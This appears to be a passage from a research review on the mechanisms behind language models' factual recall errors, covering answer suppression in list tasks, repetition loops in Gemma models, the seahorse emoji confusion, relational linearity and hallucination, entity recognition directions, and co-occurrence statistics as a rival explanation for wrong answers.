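In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how earlier answers affect the model's internal computation. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only lists with three correct answers. This left 116 to 1,285 lists for each combination of model and dataset.

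They first compared the output of each attention and MLP layer with the vocabulary keys to see which tokens each layer promoted. In the middle layers, attention carries the subject, such as the country, to the last position. MLP layers then promote all three answers, including those already on the list. Attention starts to suppress the earlier answers only from about layer 28 of 32, and the MLP layers reinforce this.

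The models seem to recall every answer each time and then subtract those they have already given, rather than recalling only the remaining ones. If so, they would repeat answers without this late correction.

Yan and Jia also used causal tracing. They added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers, then restored individual components. In both cases, the best restorations raised the probability of the next answer by about 55 percentage points or more. The model therefore relies on both the subject and the earlier answers.

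In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to an earlier answer and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. With attention intact, the MLP layers lowered the logit of the earlier answer and raised those of the new ones. Listing an answer thus helps the model avoid repeating it and recall others. This supports the view that part of ICN's benefit comes from the added context.

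The three-key example shows how such suppression could interact with key similarity. Suppose the late layers suppress "P" by subtracting three times its key from the query, which moves the query from (4, 1) to (1, 1).

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Q | 3.9 | 1.05 | −2.85 |
| Rac | 3.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 |

"Rac" now ranks first, because suppressing "P" also suppresses "Q". The similarity that raised the wrong answer also helps to remove it. But the same mechanism would sometimes remove right answers. For example, suppressing the token "San" after San Diego has been listed would also lower the score of San Francisco. Yan and Jia did not measure the similarity of the keys, so it is unclear how far suppression spreads in practice.

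### When suppression fails

If MLP layers promote old answers along with new ones, weak suppression should let the model repeat an old answer. Yan and Jia could not observe this because they excluded lists with errors. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about such lists from the Gemma 4 chat models.

One of their prompts asked for the 88 constellations. With thinking off, the small E2B model fell into a loop in seven of eight attempts. In one of those seven, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". The numbering continued normally to 88.

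The list seems to have been running in alphabetical order, since entry 47 was Virgo and entry 48 was Volans. Only Vulpecula comes after Volans, so the model had reached the end of its list with half the constellations missing. This is a more obvious explanation for the repetition than similarity between answers. Once the model had written "Volans" a few times, the text itself became a pattern to continue. Models have attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text, and these heads counteract the suppression of answers already listed. Listing an answer can therefore make the model less or more likely to repeat it, depending on which effect is stronger.

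Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop the loops by editing a few components in each of four models, such as three of the 430,080 MLP neurons in E4B. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts on prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits. The chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size in E4B but did no better than random edits in the 26-billion-parameter model.

The headline edit, which reversed the sign of one neuron in E2B, held up less well. It removed all 13 loops from the 128 attempts the researchers had used to choose it, but only reduced the loops from six to four on 96 new attempts. Their method of ranking neurons also gave quite different results for different loops. The edits show that a small part of a model can influence repetition, but not that this part normally suppresses earlier answers.

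Stopping the loops did not help the models list the missing facts either. Three of the four edited models covered almost the same share of each list as the originals, and coverage in E2B fell from 80% to 70%.

A common remedy, the repetition penalty, lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used but does not move the query. Its side effects resemble what happens in the three-key example when the model may not use "P". At a strong setting, E4B turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". In Rust code, it replaced the command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist. In each case, a similar-looking token replaced the penalized one. Nearby vocabulary keys could explain this, but Lazaridis and colleagues did not compare the keys.

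### The seahorse emoji

A model can also get stuck because no right answer exists. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users noticed that many chat models asserted that there was one and then produced one wrong emoji after another. Kimi K2, for instance, produced a unicorn, then a horse three times, and finally the correct answer that there is no seahorse emoji. Another model kept producing the same dolphin, along with text noting the repetition.

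The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's geometric explanation. To print a seahorse emoji, a model builds a final query something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No vocabulary key matches this combination, so the output layer selects the closest one.

A toy version has one dimension each for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the query is (1, 1, 1). A seahorse emoji with the key (1, 1, 1) would have a logit of 3. Without it, the horse emoji, with the key (0, 1, 1), and the tropical fish, with the key (1, 0, 1), tie at 2. Whichever is chosen is only a partial match, and rejecting it leaves the other.

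*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who looked for this combination with the logit lens. The lens decoded the middle layers of a Llama model as "sea" and "horse", along with the fragment that begins an emoji. At that stage, the model was therefore assembling the right description rather than one of a horse or a unicorn.

These readings support the first half of the explanation, but they don't establish that the model outputs the wrong emoji because that emoji's key is similar to the one it needs. One could test this by building a row for a seahorse emoji from the directions for "seahorse" and "emoji" and adding it to the unembedding matrix. If the explanation is right, the model should output the new token and then stop producing other emojis.

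Geometry also doesn't explain why the model answers that a seahorse emoji exists. Vogel suggests that models may have learned this from people, many of whom remember such an emoji, or inferred it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. The loop begins with this false answer, and similar keys can at most determine which emojis follow.

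Some newer models no longer make this mistake. In 2026 comparisons by the software company Opper, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered that there was no seahorse emoji. Grok 4.20 answered that there was one and gave the code for the bison emoji.

The loop resembles in-context navigation with no correct key. After the model prints a unicorn, the emoji becomes part of its input, and the model identifies it as a unicorn. The rejected emoji may then lower its own logit at the next attempt, but the query is still for a seahorse, so the model prints another partial match. The loop can end only if the model gives up the search, as Kimi K2 eventually did.

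### Rejecting an answer without finding the right one

Similar failures occur when the right answer does exist. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes a model that named the Oder as the river flowing through the German city of Braunschweig, then added in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through the city. The model never named the right river, the Oker.

The two names differ by one letter, so the model may have confused similar representations, but frequency could explain the error equally well because the Oder is a much better-known river. The paper's own hypothesis is that a model "dictates" its text, meaning that it can comment on a word it has produced but cannot take it back.

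When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer responses, the larger Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, could keep correcting themselves for thousands of tokens. The researchers call this "doom looping." While trying to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter model kept returning to one episode's title, rejected it each time, and even wrote that it was looping. The neuron edits mostly turned exact repetition into repeated self-correction. The researchers think the models lack a precise memory of the fact, though they did not establish the cause.

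None of these cases shows whether a model's next guess tends to be close to the one it has just rejected. One could test this by telling a model that its answer is wrong, recording the new answer, and comparing the two answers' vocabulary keys. The test would need a baseline of other candidates of the same type and frequency, because a second wrong band will resemble the first simply by being a band.

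How much a correction helps also depends on how likely the right answer already was. In the three-key example, ruling out "P" raises the probability of "Rac" from 19% to 33% even if the query doesn't move. But suppose a model has never learned to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis and considers 100 bands equally likely. Ruling out five wrong ones raises the probability of Oasis only from 1% to about 1.05%. Berglund and colleagues found something close to this in their reversal experiments, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Listing wrong answers would stop such a model from repeating them, but the model would mostly name other wrong bands instead.

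## Whether similarity between questions or entities predicts errors

If similar representations cause recall errors, measurements of a model's internal vectors should predict which facts it gets wrong and what it answers instead. Several studies have found such patterns, but most only correlated vectors with errors, and nearly all used forward questions. Another possible explanation for the patterns is that texts that often mention two things together make their vectors similar and also make one of them a likely answer to questions about the other.

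### Relations that one formula can describe

A relation is linear if a single formula can turn the model's vector for any subject into a close approximation of its vector for the right object. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make up answers more often about linear relations than about others.

For each relation, such as the country a landmark is in, they recorded the subject's vector s halfway through the model and the object's vector o near the end. They then fitted one matrix W and one vector b to three quarters of the facts:

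predicted object = Ws + b

On the remaining facts, they measured how much better the prediction matched the direction of the right object than the subject's own vector did:

Δcos = average of [cos(predicted object, o) − cos(s, o)]

For example, suppose s = (1, 0), o = (0.6, 0.8) and the formula predicts (0.8, 0.6). The subject has a cosine of 0.6 with the object and the prediction has a cosine of 0.96, so the improvement, Δcos, is 0.36. In the study's examples, Δcos was 0.62 for the CEOs of companies and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks.

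The researchers then tested four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. Declining was the only correct response, but the models often answered anyway. One placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. On average, Llama 3.1 8B made up an answer 21% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 87% of the time.

All four models made up answers more often for the more linear relations. The correlation across the 15 relations ranged from 0.58 in Llama to 0.84 in Mistral. Across all 60 pairs of a model and a relation, the partial correlation was about 0.68, controlling for differences between the models and the length of the question or name. The 60 pairs are weaker evidence than 60 independent pairs would be, because all four models answered questions about the same 15 relations.

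Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible object when a relation is linear, because the formula gives an output for any subject. Similarity would cause this error, since a linear formula sends similar inputs to similar outputs. If the vector for Tedoso Hall resembles those of real halls, the formula will return something close to the name of a country. No such formula works well for CEOs, so a model without a stored fact about the company has no obvious candidate and is more likely to decline to answer.

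The study did not test this mechanism. A direct test would be to apply the fitted formula to each invented subject and check whether the output is closest to the model's answer. If the formula's output for Tedoso Hall were closest to France while the model answered "United States", the correlation would need another explanation.

The results also depend on the instruction to answer in a single short phrase. Without it, the share of made-up answers fell from 87% to 27% in Qwen and from 21% to 0.1% in Llama. Telling the models to answer "I don't know" when unsure reduced the share to 4% or less in every model, which left too few errors for a useful correlation. Linearity therefore helps predict where a model will make up answers only when the prompt makes the model likely to answer.

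Among the questions about real subjects that the models chose to answer, they were right more often when the relation was more linear. Δcos therefore does not simply indicate confusion. Whatever it measures may help a model find the right answer when the model has stored the fact and a plausible wrong answer when it has not.

### What else linear relations have in common

Linear relations tend to have few possible answers. There are far fewer countries and constellations than CEOs, and a short list of well-known answers makes guessing easier. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of different answers, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, the link between linearity and made-up answers was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088), though it remained significant under five other controls for the range of answers.

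If all the answers to a relation have similar vectors, setting W to zero and b to the average answer vector would produce a prediction close to every one of them without using the subject. A high Δcos can therefore result from similarity among the answers, even if the model has no rule for getting from each subject to its object.

Constellations may be such a case. Lu and colleagues give them a Δcos of 0.92. But Hernandez and colleagues, who created the set of relations, used a stricter test, checking whether a linear formula led to the same next token as the full model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did so less than 30% of the time for stars and their constellations. The two figures come from different methods, but both would be expected if the formula reached the region where constellation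 names lie without picking out the right one.

This can't fully explain the results for every relation. Lu and colleagues ran a version of the stricter test on their own models and found that its results correlated with Δcos at 0.86 to 0.90. On average, their formulas matched the model's first token 53 to 56% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the relation's most common token, so the formulas did use information about the subject.

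Frequency is another possible common cause. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 relations appeared together in the training data of three models. They used linear formulas to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give another object from the same relation, for example making it say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of these edits correlated with the logarithm of the average number of joint appearances at 0.82.

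The edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo 7B and 4,400 for OLMo 1B. Relations that reached the threshold early in training were already linear then. Linear relations are therefore largely the ones whose pairs appear together most often in the training data.

A model that has read thousands of sentences placing landmarks in countries may have learned to finish such sentences whether or not it knows the landmark. Frequent relations would then be both more linear and more likely to produce made-up answers, even if neither caused the other. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this. Merullo and colleagues intervened on the models to measure linearity, but they counted the training texts without changing them, so the link they found between linearity and frequency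 is also a correlation. Both studies tested only forward lookups.

Linearity was also associated with the kind of wrong answer a model gave. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects and found that 81% were plausible, such as the wrong country for a landmark. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. But the grading favoured relations with famous answers, such as countries, because it counted only things that really exist as plausible. When a model invented a "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the answer counted as implausible even though it was of the right type.

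### Errors that look like correct answers

A model can give a wrong answer about a real person because that answer is genuinely associated with the person. For example, a model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together might answer that he was born there. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that promote facts about the subject whether or not the question asks for them, which could contribute to such errors.

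In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared these errors with others that depend little on the subject. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They labelled the error an associated hallucination if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination if it was smaller. In Llama, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

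They then compared the last-position vectors of different questions within each group. In the early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 for correct answers and for both kinds of error. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

The high starting values are expected, since many of the questions differ only in the person's name. As information about that person reaches the last position, the vectors move apart. In unassociated errors, less of this information arrives, so the vectors remain more alike. Similar question vectors therefore accompany errors, but here the similarity is probably a result of the failed lookup, not its cause.

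Similarity between entities might influence which answer the model gives. If the vectors for fifty unfamiliar people are close together, the model could give the same common name for many of their fathers. Cheang and colleagues did not report how often wrong answers repeated across people, which would help test this.

Associated errors overlapped almost completely with correct answers, which limits how well a detector can find them. The separation score, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for complete overlap, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers but 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers. The table shows, for Llama, the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

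| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Training the model to decline questions had a similar limit. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Even after training on associated errors, the model declined only 33% of other questions that had led to such errors.

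Part of the overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so they were bound to resemble correct answers in some respects. Disturbing the vectors directly at the subject and at the last position also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, but those effects may depend on the same flow of information. The cosines could also reflect the mix of questions. If unassociated errors included more questions about one relation, such as mothers, their vectors would be more alike for that reason alone.

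Although blocking attention is an intervention, Cheang and colleagues used it to sort the errors into groups, so the link between the groups and their geometry is still a correlation. They did not test reversed facts, but unassociated errors might be more common in reverse because they mostly concern obscure people, and reverse questions often start from the less famous member of a pair, as in the celebrity test. Unassociated errors made up 94% of answers for the least popular third of subjects, compared with 34% for the most popular third.

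### Recognising the entity in a question

The clearest interventions concern whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* to look for directions in the residual stream that indicate whether a model recognises a name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each internal vector into a small number of directions chosen from a large learned set.

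They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they found directions active almost only for known entities and others active almost only for unknown ones. The same directions distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs.

These directions distinguished names that look alike, so a name can closely resemble a famous one without the model treating it as familiar. The direction for known entities was active for "Michael Jordan", while the direction for unknown ones was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same happened with the film "12 Angry Men" and the invented "20 Angry Men".

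Adding the unknown direction to the residual stream made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model decline almost every question about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline to answer where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Adding the known direction had a smaller effect, but in one example it led the model to state a date of birth for an invented baseball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

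The directions also changed how the model gathered information. When the researchers added the unknown direction, the attention heads that extract facts attended less to the entity, even when it was famous. This suggests how unassociated errors could arise. These heads attend less to a name that the model doesn't recognise, so little information about it reaches the last position, and the model answers without it.

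Recognition determines whether the model attempts an answer, not which answer it gives. The model recognises the entity rather than the particular fact, which could cause errors in reverse lookup. For example, it might recognise the Boardwalk as a Manchester club and attempt an answer, although it has never learned to recall Oasis when given the club. Ferrando and colleagues asked only forward questions, so they did not test for this.

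The researchers separately looked for signs that a model was about to answer incorrectly. In a small Gemma chat model, one direction was more active before a random error than before a random correct answer about 73% of the time. It was also active on texts about unknown causes and undisclosed details. This result is a correlation, because the researchers did not change that direction to see whether the errors changed.

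### Correct answers without recall

Comparisons of right and wrong answers usually assume that a right answer shows recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) showed why this assumption is unsafe. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may have guessed from the Swedish-sounding name.

They separated exact recall from answers based on such heuristics, from guesses and from ordinary text completion, then applied causal tracing to each. Exact recall depended on the middle MLP layers, in line with the standard account. Heuristics and guesses depended more on late MLP layers at the last position. Averaging over all correct answers would therefore mix different mechanisms and might not describe any of them well.

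Correct guesses can distort a comparison between right and wrong answers. Suppose a measurement identifies recall perfectly, and half of a model's correct answers come from recall, while the other half and all the errors are guesses. The measurement would then rank a random correct answer above a random error only 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The overlap between right and wrong answers would look like confusion between stored facts, even though the guesses involved no stored facts.

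Cheang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out relations that a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship. But they sorted only the errors, not the correct answers, by how much each depended on the subject. The problem may be larger for Lu and colleagues' accuracy results, because a landmark's country is far easier to guess than a company's CEO. Some of the higher accuracy on linear relations could therefore come from lucky guesses.

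Saynova and colleagues intervened on the models to separate kinds of prediction, not to test similarity between entities. They also used forward prompts.

### Which wrong answer a model gives

The similarity hypothesis has to predict which wrong answer a model will give, as well as whether it will err. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing the similarity of models' internal representations of words with the associations the models make between those words.

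The researchers tested eight models on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model saw a noun and 16 other words and chose the two most closely related to the noun. In the other, it freely produced five words it associated with the noun. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the patterns in more than 17 million trials with the cosine similarities of the nouns' vectors.

The choices from a list matched the internal similarities much better than the free associations did. They also helped predict similarities for words left out of the analysis, beyond what other language models' vectors could predict. The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks mainly to the data. Every noun appeared as an option for every other noun, whereas free responses were spread over a huge vocabulary and overlapped little. The difference therefore may not mean that similarity matters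 more when a model chooses from a list than when it answers an open question.

The study is correlational and concerns word meanings, not facts or their reversals. The researchers also explicitly asked the models for related words, so some link between the models' choices and internal similarity would be expected. A question about a band's first gig has a much more specific answer.

Vectors inside language models tend to share a large common component, which makes nearly all of them look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector before calculating similarity. Cheang and colleagues do not mention doing this, so their cosines of 0.9 in early layers may mostly reflect what all the questions share.

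In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) try to explain particular wrong answers more directly. They combine several existing techniques, including patching, to build a network of concepts for each layer of a model. Each link represents how strongly one concept leads to another.

In their main factual example, a model has to identify the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor but answers with Elon Musk. They attribute this to the model associating "Elon" and "tech" with "Musk" so strongly that the association outweighs the rest of the prompt. The example resembles a reverse lookup because the model has to get from a description to a name. It is the only such example in the studies discussed here.

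To measure such conflicts, the researchers divide the strength of the links that support the correct interpretation by the strength of all the active links:

score = strength of correct links / strength of all active links

If the links to the right answer have a total strength of 2 and those to the wrong answer 6, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. The average score correlated with the error rate at −0.863, so models with relatively weaker links to the right answer tended to make more errors.

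This correlation is less informative than it looks because the score comes from the final layer, where a strong link to the wrong answer nearly amounts to giving the wrong answer. Calculating the score also requires knowing in advance which links are correct. Bhatia and colleagues describe a "commitment layer" after which an error can no longer be reversed, and in one example the error was settled by layer 28. But they inferred this from the scores and did not show that later interventions fail. They acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the competing pathways.

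The Musk example also has a simpler explanation. In ordinary text, "Musk" follows "Elon" far more often than "Ganor" does, so a model could output "Musk" even if its vectors for the two men were not at all alike.

### Co-occurrence as a rival explanation

Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with another Manchester band. The band's vector may be close to that of Oasis, which would fit the similarity hypothesis. But the band's name may also appear in many texts about the club. Those texts could produce both the similarity and the error, so measuring the vectors would not show whether the similarity caused the error.

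Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the effect of such statistics by controlling the training data. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and linked surnames to attribute values. Each person had the value linked to their surname with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. They trained models with 100 million to a billion parameters on half of the people and tested them on others who were not in the training data.

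As ρ increased, the models more often made up confident answers that matched the surname. Detectors that used the answer's probability, attention or internal vectors all got worse at identifying these errors. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and larger models did no better. Detection declined in the same way in a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters that the researchers trained further on the invented people.

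Because this experiment intervenes on the training data, it shows that a statistical association can cause the errors and determine which wrong answer the model gives. Surnames followed the same scheme at every value of ρ, so the names themselves were no more alike when the errors became more frequent. Training may still have drawn the vectors of people with the same surname closer together as ρ increased, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

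Their mathematical analysis of kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new case from its similarity to the training cases, suggests how the two explanations fit together. In one region of the input space, 99% of the cases have the same label. In another, the labels are split evenly and at random. New cases are equally close to training cases in both regions, but kernel regression makes confident predictions only where nearly all the nearby training cases have the same label.

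If a new case has four equally similar neighbours, all labelled +1, their average is 1 and the prediction is confident, but if two are labelled +1 and two −1, the average is 0. Similar cases therefore indicate an answer only if they share the same one. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, confidence for new cases approaches 0.98 in the first region and zero in the second. The result extends to some very wide neural networks, but it does not show that trained language models behave the same way.

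On this view, co-occurrence and similarity can together produce an error. An unfamiliar person may share a surname with known people, and the training data determine whether that surname is associated with a single answer. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced realistic place names with random identifiers, their models forgot far fewer known facts. Changing either the names or the co-occurrence statistics can therefore change the errors.

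Wang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. For each question in a factual benchmark, they calculated the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mentioned the entities in the question and those that mentioned the entities in the model's answer. The overlap is the number of articles mentioning both divided by the number mentioning at least one. If 20 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.17.

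When the overlap was higher, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. In two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, the detectors also performed worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing when the overlap was highest. These results are correlations, and Wikipedia is only a rough guide to the models' training data. The researchers did not report separate results for forward and reverse questions.

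Reverse questions could separate similarity from co-occurrence as explanations for errors if the candidate answers were chosen carefully. For a question about the Boardwalk whose answer is Oasis, one group of candidates could be bands whose vectors resemble that of Oasis but whose names rarely appear in texts about the club. A second group, matched with the first for overall fame, could be bands with less similar vectors whose names often appear in those texts. Wrong answers should come from the first group if similarity explains the errors, and from the second if co-occurrence does.
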